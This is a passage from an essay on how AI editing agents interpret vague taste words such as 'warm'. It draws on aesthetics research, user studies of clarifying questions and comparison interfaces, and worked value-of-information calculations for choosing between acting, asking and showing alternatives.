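A mixed song is also a product of human culture, so how much people like it may depend largely on individual taste, but these studies used only images. They also asked what people liked, whereas a user who types "warmer" is mainly describing a sound. People can agree that a vocal is warm but disagree about whether it is good.

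In *Warm, lively, rough?*, Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) had 100 students rate three abstract artworks on 14 scales, including "warm–cold" and "dislike–like". Private judgment accounted for 34 percent of the stable variation in warmth ratings and 86 percent in liking ratings. With 50 new participants, the figures were 41 and 85 percent. In both studies, shared judgment accounted for most of the variation only in warmth, heaviness and happiness.

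Three artworks are a small sample, and the agreement on warmth depended on color. When participants saw only the black lines from the same artworks, the private share for "warm–cold" rose to 96 percent. So "warm" can have a shared meaning in one material and almost no shared meaning in another. An agent may therefore be able to learn what most people call a warm photo and still not know which warm photo the user will like.

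### The ceiling on a common score

These shares set a limit on any score that ignores who the user is. Write a person's stable rating of an item as a shared part plus a private part:

rating = S + P

Let the rating have a variance of 1, of which S contributes s and P contributes 1 − s. The private parts average out over people, so a score that is the same for everyone can only follow S. The best such score is S itself, and its correlation with one person's rating is, on average:

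r = s / (√s × 1) = √s

If half the stable variation is shared, the ceiling is √0.5, or about 0.71. For each ceiling, the last column of the table gives the share of pairs that a perfect common score would put in the same order as one person would, assuming ratings follow bell curves. Guessing would get 50 percent of pairs right.

| Judgment | Shared fraction s | Ceiling √s | Pairs in the right order |
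|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of faces (Hönekopp) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 75% |
| Attractiveness of 100 male faces | 0.64 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Liking for 100 abstract artworks | 0.26 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Warmth of three abstract artworks | 0.66 | 0.81 | 80% |
| Liking for the same three artworks | 0.14 | 0.37 | 62% |

Collecting more ratings can't raise the limit on how well an average predicts one person's taste. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings from two random halves of the participants had a correlation of 0.976 across a set of images, but the ratings of two individual participants had an average correlation of only 0.40. A reward model trained on the averages could predict them very accurately and still often be wrong about the person using it.

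The same reasoning works with the error left in if the correlation between two people replaces s. For these images, the result is √0.40, or 0.63. *On the beauty of vases* measured this kind of relationship directly for other objects and found an average correlation of 0.64 between one person's ratings and the mean of everyone else's. For the crowdsourced "warm" curves, the estimate is √0.2, or about 0.45, so the crowd's average curve only loosely resembles the one a typical participant taught.

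Real scores also predict the average opinion imperfectly, so a score's expected correlation with one person is its correlation with the average multiplied by the ceiling. In the test by Deng and colleagues, LAION-CLAP's correlation with listeners' mean ratings of instruments averaged 0.117. Even with a ceiling as high as 0.81, its expected correlation with one listener would be about 0.09. For that task, the network's errors are a far bigger problem than disagreement among users, which becomes the main obstacle only once a score predicts the average well.

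The ceiling also drops as a search narrows to its best candidates. Leder and colleagues chose artworks and faces of widely varying appeal because private taste counts for more among similar items. Suppose shared and private taste each contribute half the variance at first, and the agent then discards everything that most people would dislike. If this leaves only a tenth of the shared variance, s falls to 0.05/0.55, or 0.09, and the ceiling to 0.30. A common score that reliably filters out bad vocals can therefore still be poor at choosing among the last few.

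### Sibley's argument

The philosopher Frank Sibley's 1959 essay *Aesthetic Concepts* gives a reason to doubt that any list of measurements could settle whether a word like "warm" applies. It contrasts words such as "delicate" and "graceful" with plain descriptions such as "pale" and "curved". Four equal sides and four right angles make a figure square, but according to Sibley, no set of plain features guarantees that a vase is delicate. Pale colors, thin walls and gentle curves usually go with delicacy, but a vase with all of them may be insipid instead. A person has to look at the vase to apply the word, and this "requires the exercise of taste, perceptiveness, or sensitivity", in a phrase that Specker and colleagues quote.

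Similarly, an equalizer boost between 200 and 500 hertz warms many voices but can make an already heavy voice muddy. An engineer could add an exception for heavy voices, then another for heavy voices in sparse arrangements, but if Sibley is right, no finite list of exceptions will guarantee a warm result.

The reply is that an agent making a first attempt doesn't need a guarantee. Sibley accepted that some features typically count toward a word, and such a tendency is enough to beat a random setting, as Text2FX did with the equalizer. A neural network can also learn from examples, rather than a written list, that the same boost helps a thin voice and hurts a heavy one. This reply seems right for the first attempt, but if Sibley is right, no measurement can confirm afterward that the vocal is now warm, so somebody still has to listen to it.

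Specker and colleagues compared 50 art history students with 50 psychology students and found no consistent difference in how much the members of each group agreed with one another. Sibley's appeal to sensitivity might suggest that trained people would agree more, and this result doesn't refute him, because students are not seasoned critics. But it gives a developer little reason to expect that expert ratings would remove the disagreement.

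### Learning one person's meaning

An agent that remembers what a user chose before can get past the ceiling, because its score no longer has to be the same for everyone. If its memory captures a fraction m of the private variation, the limit becomes:

r = √(s + m × (1 − s))

When s = 0.5, capturing half of the private part raises the limit from 0.71 to 0.87 and the share of pairs in the right order from 75 to 83 percent.

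Storing a user's private taste is only useful if that taste lasts. In the study by Leder and colleagues, people's first ratings and their ratings a week later correlated at 0.71 on average for artworks and 0.80 for faces, so much of what looks like idiosyncrasy is stable enough to store. A single reaction to a sound is weaker evidence. If one rating of an equalized clip has a reliability of 0.41, the median in the SocialEQ sessions, the average of four ratings has a reliability of about 0.74. The agent should therefore treat one accepted edit as a hint and rely on the preference only after several.

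The best recent evidence that such learning helps comes from Li and colleagues' Meta-PO (2025). People were satisfied with more photos when the system could draw on earlier users' choices. But it matched each new user to other people, and the study didn't test remembering what the same user means by "warm" from one project to the next. Stylianou and colleagues suggest tuning their model to each listener based on reactions to its settings, but leave this for future work.

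When an agent remembers what a user means by "warm", it should also record the effect and the starting sound. The meaning of "warm" changes with the effect, so the agent can infer little from a saved equalizer curve about how much distortion the same person would call warm. A curve that the user liked on a thin guitar may also be wrong for a boomy vocal. The user should be able to override the memory for a song that needs something else.

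A singer who supplies a record with the right kind of warmth doesn't have to share anyone's definition of "warm". In the TimberAgent stress test by He and colleagues (2026), reducing every description to "warm guitar tone" hurt the search by text but not the search by audio example. But a reference record also has its own reverb, loudness and vocalist, and the agent has to find out which of these to copy. One sensible way to combine words and examples would be to keep the recordings that a user has called warm and look for what they have in common, which would separate the warmth from the other features of each record.

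### If everyone gets the average

If an agent has no memory or references, its simplest policy is to give every user the average reading of a word. In SocialEQ, the total variance of the "warm" curves was about 31 out of a possible 40, so a single average curve would remove an estimated 78 percent of the variation in their shapes. The true loss is smaller because some of that variation was noise.

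The average "warm" curve is also bland, with a little under half the strength of a typical individual curve, because boosts and cuts partly cancel. Software can scale it back up, but the shape remains a compromise. Choosing the most popular reading avoids the compromise but fails everyone in the minority. If 40 percent of singers want less harshness and the agent always adds body, those singers get the wrong vocal every time they ask.

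Image generators trained on HPSv2 produced oversaturated pictures, which is direct evidence that optimizing one score can push many different requests toward one look. That drift came from a faulty score, but optimizing a perfect measure of average taste would also narrow the results, because they would reflect only the tastes people share.

None of these studies compared the finished work of people who used such agents with the work of people who didn't, so the broader fear that songs and films will all sound and look alike, or that people will come to accept the software's "warm" as what the word means, remains speculation. Presets already reduce variety by giving the same settings to everyone who picks them. But the settings for "clear" differed between Audition and Live, and one agent working across many programs could remove that difference too. A developer could check for this by recording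 the settings that users finally keep after asking for "warm". If those settings grew more alike over the years while users still kept undoing the first attempt, people would probably be settling for the average, not coming to prefer it.

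## What questions and choices cost the user

An agent that asks the singer a question, or lets them choose between clips, doesn't have to give everyone the average "warm". But answering or choosing takes the singer's time, and may also change how closely they listen to the result and what they decide they want.

### People check less after answering questions

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with an assistant's answer after it has asked them clarifying questions. Each of the 180 participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment or planning a night in New York. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference. For example, participants buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week, but could install it themselves or pay someone to do it.

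Half the participants got an answer immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, covering two of the three parts, and then got an answer based on their choices. The researchers had prepared all the answers, and two of the three that each person saw broke one requirement. For example, one answer allowed for the wish to install the lock oneself but recommended a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. Participants could find every error by comparing the answer with a list of requirements on the screen.

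In the table, d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The last two values of d are estimates from the reported averages.

| | No questions | Two questions | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | −0.54 |
| Time evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | −0.42 |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Correct answers accepted | 61% | 76% | |
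| Answers with an error accepted | 39% | 52% | |
| Confidence in using the answer (0 to 100) | 61 | 68 | about 0.3 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | about 0.3 |

All these differences are statistically significant, though none is large. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty answers barely changed, from 22 to 24 percentage points. The questions therefore seem to have made people readier to accept any answer without making them worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the answers now matched people's preferences. People asked for a different option on grounds of preference for 11 percent of answers, down from 19 percent.

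People who had answered questions accepted more errors, mostly in the parts the questions had covered. They accepted 60 percent of answers with an error in one of those parts and 43 percent of answers with an error elsewhere. The group without questions accepted 39 percent. People also pointed out the error less often when it was in a part they had been asked about (23 percent of the time) than when it was elsewhere (37 percent).

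The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the assistant or in how often they reported errors overall. But people who had answered questions felt better understood by the assistant and felt less need to double-check. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make that part of the task feel settled, or that people may look less closely at a paragraph that reflects their own choice. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the assistant always followed the choices people had made.

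Questions may not save time overall, because the shorter reading times exclude the time people spent answering. Still, participants didn't seem to mind the questions. They rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17 percent agreed that answering took extra effort.

### When the user can hear the result

A singer can check whether a vocal sounds warmer by playing it, which is easier than comparing 200 words of advice with a list. If the agent asks about harshness and then leaves the vocal harsh, the singer will probably notice. The singer also has to keep the resulting song, whereas participants in the experiment didn't have to buy the lock.

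The risk is greater for things the singer isn't listening for. Suppose the singer asks for less harshness, and the agent's edit also dulls the consonants, making some words hard to follow. The singer, listening for harshness, hears that it's gone and accepts the edit. Checking also becomes harder when the agent changes many things at once. A film editor who has answered two questions about "moody" may feel understood, watch only three clips and approve two hundred. Nobody has tested either situation.

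Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant itself should take more care in checking the parts it has asked the user about. An agent could run speech recognition on the vocal before and after the edit, and warn the singer if it recognizes fewer words afterward.

### Questions compared with suggestions

An assistant can make suggestions instead of asking questions. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 486 people, who each had to find a new use for a car part such as a camera or a sensor. One group worked alone and another had an ordinary chatbot. The other three groups wrote a first idea and then worked with an assistant that asked questions, made three suggestions at a time, or rewrote the idea for them. All the assistants used GPT-4.1.

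Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. The researchers measured variety by how far each idea's embedding was from the average embedding of the other ideas in its group. Participants rated how much the idea felt like their own and how much mental effort the task took.

| Type of help | Quality | Variety | Ownership (1 to 7) | Effort (0 to 100) |
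|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Only questions (d = 0.36) and rewriting (d = 0.55) improved quality significantly over working alone. Rewriting produced the best ideas for the least effort, but they were more alike and felt less like the participants' own. Suggestions took almost as much effort as questions and brought no clear gain. Maier and colleagues think a fully developed suggestion makes people fixate on one idea, while an open question leaves them something to work out. In a sample of 20 conversations with the suggesting assistant, a quarter of the participants added nothing of their own and just over half added only small details.

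In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students, and the results for quality were similar. Compared with no help, questions raised quality by 0.49 standard deviations, rewriting by 0.50 and suggestions by 0.04. The results for variety were less consistent. This time, people who received suggestions had much more varied ideas than people whose ideas the model rewrote (d = 1.04), and the advantage of questions was smaller (d = 0.39).

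These results don't show that questions alone are better than suggestions, because the questioning assistant also supplied facts and analogies and helped people consider alternative ideas before questioning them about one. The suggestions were text for people to build on, not finished results, so the experiment provides little evidence about choosing between clips that a singer can hear.

The right balance also depends on how involved the user wants to be. A songwriter may gladly put in more effort to feel more ownership of the song, while someone who wants a warmer vocal quickly may prefer a tool like the rewriting assistant, especially since outside experts thought its ideas were at least as good.

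### How many alternatives are too many

Choice overload means that having more options makes people less satisfied or less willing to choose. The evidence is mixed. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 experimental conditions. Some showed strong overload, while others showed no effect or a benefit from more options. The University of Chicago's *Too many choices?* (2010) reports that the researchers could not identify conditions that reliably produce overload.

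Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analyzed 99 observations covering 7,202 people and reached a different conclusion. They found that larger sets did cause overload once they accounted for four conditions. Overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they mainly wanted to keep effort low.

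All four can apply to a request for a warmer vocal. The clips may differ in several ways at once, and the singer has to remember one while listening to the next. The singer may have typed "warmer" because they had no clearer idea of what they wanted, and may have turned to an agent to avoid the work of adjusting an equalizer. So users who don't yet know what they want have the most to gain from hearing alternatives, but they are also the most likely to find a large set a burden.

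Most of this research concerns products, and none of it gives a maximum number of clips. The conditions do suggest how to make a set easier to use. A set of clips that differ in one respect is less complex than a set that differ in five, and playing them at the same loudness removes one distraction. Sequential Gallery could show 25 pictures at once, but playing 25 ten-second clips one after another would take more than four minutes.

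### How people give their answers

How an agent asks for a choice also affects how much work the user has to do. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six interfaces in a study written up in 2022 and released in October 2026. Half of the 360 participants adjusted the colors of photos through five hidden parameters, and the other half improved summaries of news articles. After each answer, a program used Bayesian optimization to choose new versions. Participants could stop after four rounds, and the program stopped after 20.

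One interface showed a single result and asked for a rating. Another showed two and asked which was better. The other four showed several results at once and asked people to rate them separately, rank them without ties, rank them with ties, or place them on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent".

Rating one result at a time worked worst, taking people significantly more rounds than comparing two. To rate single results, people have to keep the same standard in mind from round to round. The singer would have to remember what "7 out of 10 for warmth" meant three versions ago, but when comparing two versions, they only have to hear which is better.

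The choice between a pair and a longer list is less clear. For the photos, a round took about 7 seconds with a pair and about 22 seconds with the scale, based on the researchers' statistical model. People needed nine or ten rounds either way, so they spent about one minute judging versions of each photo with pairs and more than three with the scale. Their satisfaction was 58 out of 100 with pairs and 60 with the scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ranking with ties took about as long as the scale, and satisfaction was somewhat higher, at 64.

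Ou and colleagues recommend the scale, mainly because the program's estimate of people's satisfaction was higher with it. That estimate depends on the form of the answers, which differed between interfaces, so people's own reports are better evidence. A longer list of photos raised reported satisfaction by two to six points, but judging took about three times as long. With sound, users also have to listen to each extra clip before judging it, which probably favors pairs even more.

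Letting people say that two results are equally good also helps. In the summary task, people who couldn't use ties in their rankings answered "I don't know" significantly more often than people who could. An agent should treat a tie differently from "I don't know". If two vocals sound equally warm to the singer, the agent can keep either, but if the singer can't judge them, it should make the difference easier to hear or ask about something else.

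This study measured time and rounds, which are only indirect signs of fatigue. To measure fatigue more directly, researchers could repeat some early comparisons near the end of a session and see whether people choose less consistently. None of the studies of galleries and pairs discussed so far did this, so it is unknown how many clips a singer can judge before their choices stop being useful.

A simple calculation shows why it matters. In the earlier example, a choice that was right 88 percent of the time raised the chance that the singer wanted less harshness from 40 to 83 percent. If a tired singer picks the right clip only 70 percent of the time, the same choice raises it to 61 percent:

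(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.61

If the agent doesn't allow for fatigue, it will still update to 83 percent and become too confident. If people do tire, their later choices should count for less. But the singer may also have learned during the session what they want, which is a reason to give later choices more weight.

### Vagueness that designers want to keep

A vague request can be useful in fashion design. Kim, Kim and Han (2024), in *I Can Embrace and Avoid Vagueness Myself*, interviewed six fashion designers about how they get from a first idea to a finished design. The designers usually began with a loose style word such as "feminine" and deliberately explored several readings of it, such as minimal or romantic, before combining colors, fabrics and shapes into one design.

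Image generators did not suit this process well, because they worked best with detailed instructions. One designer objected that "design isn't something that's fully defined from the start". An agent that began by asking this designer about colors, fabric and fit would be asking for decisions the designer wanted to make later.

Kim and colleagues built CLAY, a system that first answers a vague request with a text list of possible substyles and the clothing details that go with them. The user picks from these or adds other words, and CLAY then generates pictures. Ten fashion professionals tried CLAY and a plain version without these steps, both using the image generator DALL-E. They needed an average of 6.6 interactions with CLAY and 11.4 with the plain version, and rated CLAY higher for matching their goals.

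One participant had thought of "outdoor" clothing only as hiking gear until CLAY's list led them to consider draped fabric. Participants also added their own words, and one used this to give a masculine design some feminine details and see what would happen. But some preferred random images or the plain version's surprising results when they had no ideas. The study had ten participants, a 75-minute session and an older image generator, so it is better evidence of how designers work than of how much CLAY helps them.

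A music agent could treat "dreamy" the same way. It could list a few directions, such as distant, soft or slowly moving, and let the musician try more than one before choosing. That would suit someone sketching a new song, but it would only delay someone who is finishing a mix and wants one vocal slightly warmer.

### Questions that bring up new decisions

Programmers face a similar problem when they give a coding agent a short request and it makes many design decisions without telling them. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant, Aporia, that asks about these decisions before it writes the code. It shows at most five yes-or-no questions at a time, with arguments for each answer. It keeps the answers in a list that the programmer can edit and writes tests to check that the code follows them.

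Fourteen programmers each used Aporia for one task and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for another, with both tools running on the same model. The tasks were deliberately open-ended, such as deciding who should be able to see what on a website for reviewing conference papers. Participants made about three times as many active decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and nine of the fourteen said Aporia had raised points they hadn't thought of.

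Afterward, participants described from memory what their program did, and the researchers checked the descriptions against the code. On average, 4.7 percent of the rules people described were wrong after using Aporia, compared with 12.1 percent after using Claude Code. Ratings of mental demand and effort did not differ significantly, so the additional decisions didn't seem to make the work feel harder.

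This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that questions make people check less, because the two studies measured different things. Aporia's users knew more about what they had asked for and what they got, while the people choosing locks and earbuds overlooked errors in a finished answer. Aporia also kept every decision in view, and several participants went back to the list to check their plans. The study had 14 participants and tested several new features at once, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the questions. A music agent could easily show a similar list, with "less harsh" and "every word clear" beside the play button to remind the singer to listen for both.

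Questions didn't always make people think. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them, and others found some questions irrelevant or too detailed. Many said they would want an agent that works this way when they were unsure of their goal or the task was critical, but would want an ordinary agent for small edits with a clear goal.

### Finding a preference and forming one

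When a user already has a preference, the agent can learn it by asking. A singer, for instance, knows whether the song has to match the rest of an album. The agent can rely on such answers because they would be much the same if it asked in a different way or an hour later.

A question helps form a preference if the user has to work out the answer on the spot. One Aporia user first assumed that administrators reviewed every paper, then decided while thinking about the questions that almost anyone could be a reviewer. Another would normally have rejected a limit on reviewers but accepted it because the code already had one. The first user seems to have thought the matter through, while the second seems mostly to have gone along with the code. An agent that records only "yes" or "no" can't distinguish between these two kinds of answer.

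The same applies to taste words. If the agent asks whether a singer wants more body or less harshness, a singer with no clear idea will probably pick one. They might have preferred a little distortion, but the question makes them less likely to consider it. An agent can reduce this risk by adding "something else" and "let me hear both" to the options. It can also test an answer by playing the two versions without labels. A singer who asked for more body but prefers the less harsh clip either didn't have a settled preference or meant something else by "body".

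The value of information formula treats the user's preferences as fixed, so it leaves out any effect a question has on them. A question may be worth more than the formula's estimate if it helps the user find a better goal, and less if it leads them to a worse one.

Seeing or hearing results can also form preferences. For example, a user of Sequential Gallery began choosing photos by criteria they hadn't had at the start. The agent should therefore treat the singer's early answers about taste as provisional and make them easy to change once the singer has heard some results. Answers about facts, such as which words must stay clear, can stand until the singer withdraws them.

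## Choosing between acting, asking and showing: a worked calculation

When a singer types "make this vocal warmer", the agent has to decide whether finding out more is worth the singer's time. Two published rules address this kind of decision, one from a research program that predates language models and the other from OpenAI's guidance for its own models.

### Two published rules

LookOut was a Microsoft research program that read a person's email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used it to show how an assistant can choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. LookOut estimates the probability p that the user wants the calendar, then compares the expected value of each option. For acting, this is:

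expected value = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The other two options have formulas of the same form. Each formula is a straight line in p, so the best option changes only where two lines cross. Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wants the calendar and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. Doing nothing is then best when p is below 0.25, asking when p is between 0.25 and 0.8, and opening the calendar when p is above 0.8.

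These two thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted window bothers people more when they are concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and less on a large screen, which lowers it. Users could also set both thresholds themselves.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version dated October 27, 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers the same decision without numbers. The assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. It should usually attempt the task, unless those consequences would be too serious or the request is too ambiguous. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another one. If a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, it should first ask about the tone and any special memories,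 because a generic card would be little help. If a user asks for the Giants' roster, it should ask which team they mean, unless it remembers that they are a San Francisco Giants fan. In Horvitz's terms, that memory raises p above the threshold for acting.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the *Model Spec* as partly a target for future behavior, so the spec doesn't show what the models do.

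A request for a warmer vocal resembles both the Rochester and card examples in some ways. The agent can make a plausible guess that the singer can correct, but the right result depends on the person. The singer has asked for an edit, so doing nothing is no longer an option, but the agent can show two versions.

### The vocal in numbers

Take the earlier example again, in which "warm" means either more body or less harshness, and the right edit is worth 10 points and the wrong one 2. The likelier reading now has probability p. A question costs 1 point, and the answer identifies the right reading 80 percent of the time. Showing two versions costs 1.5 points more than making one, and the singer's choice identifies the right reading 95 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare the options:

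acting = 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

asking = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 7.4

showing = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 − 1.5 = 8.1

The formulas for asking and showing assume that the agent follows the singer's answer or choice. The table gives the results for two values of p. Its last column covers a further case, in which the agent applies one edit to 200 photos.

| | Vocal, p = 0.6 | Vocal, p = 0.9 | 200 photos, p = 0.9 |
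|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 6.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Ask | 7.4 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Show | 8.1 | 8.1 | 6.5 |

At p = 0.6, showing is best. At p = 0.9, acting is best, and a question is a waste of time because the answer can't change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that the singer wants body and the singer answers "less harshness". By Bayes' rule, the probability of body falls only to:

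(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

The agent should therefore still add body, and asking is worth 9.2 − 1 = 8.2. The agent should keep to its own guess whenever p is above 0.8, because that guess is then more reliable than the singer's answer. It would also irritate the singer to answer a question and then hear the agent do the opposite.

Acting becomes better than asking when p exceeds 0.675, and better than showing when p exceeds 0.7625. Asking is never the best option with these numbers. At p = 0.6, asking would beat showing only if answers were right more than 89 percent of the time, or if the singer's choices were right less than 86 percent of the time. A tired singer could easily choose less accurately than that, so the advantage of showing depends on keeping the comparison easy.

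### One decision for 200 photos

Now suppose a photographer asks for a "warmer" look across 200 photos. The right edit is still worth 10, but the wrong one is worth −30 because it spoils the whole set. With the agent's confidence still at p = 0.9, acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6.0. Showing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 − 1.5 = 6.5, so it is now the better choice.

Let L be the difference in value between the right result and the wrong one, which is 8 points for the vocal and 40 for the photos. Acting is better than showing when p is above:

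0.95 − 1.5 / L

This gives a threshold of 0.76 for the vocal and 0.91 for the photos. The threshold never exceeds 0.95, however serious the mistake, because an agent that is more than 95 percent sure has nothing to gain from a choice that is right 95 percent of the time.

A fixed rule such as "act when 80 percent sure" would therefore be right for the vocal and wrong for the photos. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, found this kind of weakness in fixed rules when they tested language models on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. One test mixed easy guesses worth 1 point with diagnoses worth 10. When the penalty for each question was low, the best fixed rule was to keep asking until the model was 90 percent confident. When the penalty was ten times higher, the best rule was to stop asking at 50 percent.

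The paper's own agent estimated the value of each question and asked only if that value exceeded the penalty for asking. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it made mistakes when the penalty was high. At the highest penalty in the mixed test, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. These tasks had correct answers, so the results support weighing the value of a question against its penalty, but they don't show that a model can do this well for a taste word like "warm".

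### Slow rendering, plain facts and easy undo

Showing becomes less attractive when rendering is slow. At p = 0.6, asking beats showing once the penalty for producing two versions rises from 1.5 points to more than 2.2. The penalty could easily get that high if the search for each version takes over a minute, as it did in some of the audio systems. The agent could avoid this by rendering only a few seconds of the chorus for the comparison.

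Asking works much better when the user can state the missing fact. A designer who asks for a "warmer" poster that must use the brand's orange can probably give the exact color 99 percent of the time. Asking is then worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 − 1 = 8.9, which beats showing and also beats acting until p reaches about 0.87. The case for asking is even clearer with a deadline, which no set of pictures can reveal.

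The agent still shouldn't ask for every fact it lacks. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents Ask2Decide, a test in which an agent must find the few facts, known only to a person, that would change its plan. The test turns each decision into an optimization problem, so a program can calculate exactly how much worse the plan could be if a fact stays unknown. It also includes matched facts that make no difference to the plan, to catch agents that ask about everything. By the same standard, the agent should ask about a poster's deadline only if an earlier date would lead it to choose a quicker edit.

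Easy undo has the opposite effect from the 200 photos because it makes L smaller. If the singer can reject a wrong edit and get the other version for 2 points of effort, L falls from 8 to 2. At p = 0.6, acting is then worth 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 9.2, compared with 8.6 for asking and 8.4 for showing. Acting stays ahead as long as L is below about 4.3.

This assumes the singer notices the mistake. A singer who hears only one version may accept it without realizing another would have been better, as the study of interface designs suggests. If singers catch only half of the wrong edits, the average penalty for a mistake is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 points, and showing is better again. With these numbers, acting first is better only if singers catch at least 62 percent of wrong edits, so an undo button is not enough by itself.

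The agent can sometimes make a large edit easier to reverse. In an example from OpenAI, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the assistant suggests archiving them instead. A photo agent could keep the 200 originals and offer one button to restore them. If that reduced L from 40 to 15, the threshold would fall from 0.91 to 0.85, and an agent at p = 0.9 could go ahead.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an agent whose estimate of the value of acting includes what it could achieve after a correction, minus the burden on the user of making one. In a test with ambiguous questions, when users could correct its answers, REVOIR needed fewer clarifying questions and corrections in total than the other methods compared.

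In another test, where the agent planned household tasks and could not rely on corrections, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' hidden preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Language models simulated all the users, and they may detect and report mistakes more reliably than people do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when given more time to think, and their answers did not consistently improve. A more capable agent may therefore not learn when to ask unless it has a method for weighing the options.

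### Where p comes from

The weak point in the calculation is p, which has to be calibrated. When the agent gives a reading a probability of 0.8, users should want that reading about 80% of the time.

A similarity score is not a probability of this kind. Suppose the version with more body has a similarity of 0.96 to "a warm vocal" and the less harsh version has 0.86. A common formula turns these scores into a probability that the singer wants body:

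p = exp(0.96/T) / (exp(0.96/T) + exp(0.86/T))

The developer chooses T. With T = 1, p is 0.52 and the agent should show both versions. With T = 0.05, p is 0.88 and it should act. With T = 0.01, p is nearly 1. The scores are the same in all three cases, so they don't determine the decision on their own.

A developer could set T by checking which versions users kept. But a value that works for guitars may not work for vocals, since the scores behaved differently across recordings. No value of T can correct a wrong ranking, because the formula always gives the higher-scoring version more than half the probability.

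Errors in p matter most when mistakes are expensive:

| | Agent believes | Truth | Agent's choice | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocal | 0.9 | 0.6 | Act | 1.3 |
| Vocal | 0.6 | 0.9 | Show | 1.1 |
| 200 photos | 0.95 | 0.6 | Act | 12.5 |
| 200 photos | 0.6 | 0.95 | Show | 1.5 |

Overconfidence and underconfidence do about equal harm for the vocal, but overconfidence does eight times as much harm as underconfidence for the photos, so an agent that doubts its own estimate there should show alternatives before a large edit.

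The simplest way to get p is to ask the language model for it. Dong and colleagues checked such estimates from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found them reasonably well calibrated for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis. Newer models may do better, but good calibration on one task evidently doesn't guarantee it on another, and nobody in these studies measured it for taste words. This matters because, according to *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), calibrated starting probabilities are key to good decisions by language-model agents when getting information uses resources.

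The crowdsourced equalizer settings could provide a starting value for p. *Word Embeddings for Automatic Equalization in Audio Mixing* (2022) describes a version of the SocialEQ data with 1,595 samples, each with a rating of how consistent the person was. A developer could discard the data from the least consistent people, group the remaining "warm" curves by shape and count how many fall in the largest group. If 34 of the 57 "warm" sessions did, p would be about 0.6, with an uncertainty range of 0.47 to 0.72. That whole range is below 0.76, so showing would still be the best choice for the vocal. But none of these people were adjusting a voice, so p might be different for vocals.

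An agent can also estimate p from the spread of a model's predictions for one request. If 8 of 11 predicted settings boost the low frequencies, p is about 0.73. Stylianou and colleagues predicted such spreads but did not test whether an agent can use them to decide when to ask. The essay system that compares ten interpretations of a description does use spread to decide this, but with fixed cutoffs rather than a calibrated probability.

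An agent could also compute several similarity scores and lower p when they disagree. None of the studies discussed here tests this for taste words, and it may not work. Scores trained on similar data may agree on the same mistake, and scores may disagree for reasons unrelated to the user. When M R and colleagues compared people's requests before and after clarifying questions, three similarity measures rose, while the similarity between the written description and the target photo fell. They suggest that the measure that fell may respond to the length and detail of the description. An agent that treated this disagreement as uncertainty about what the user wanted would have been misled.

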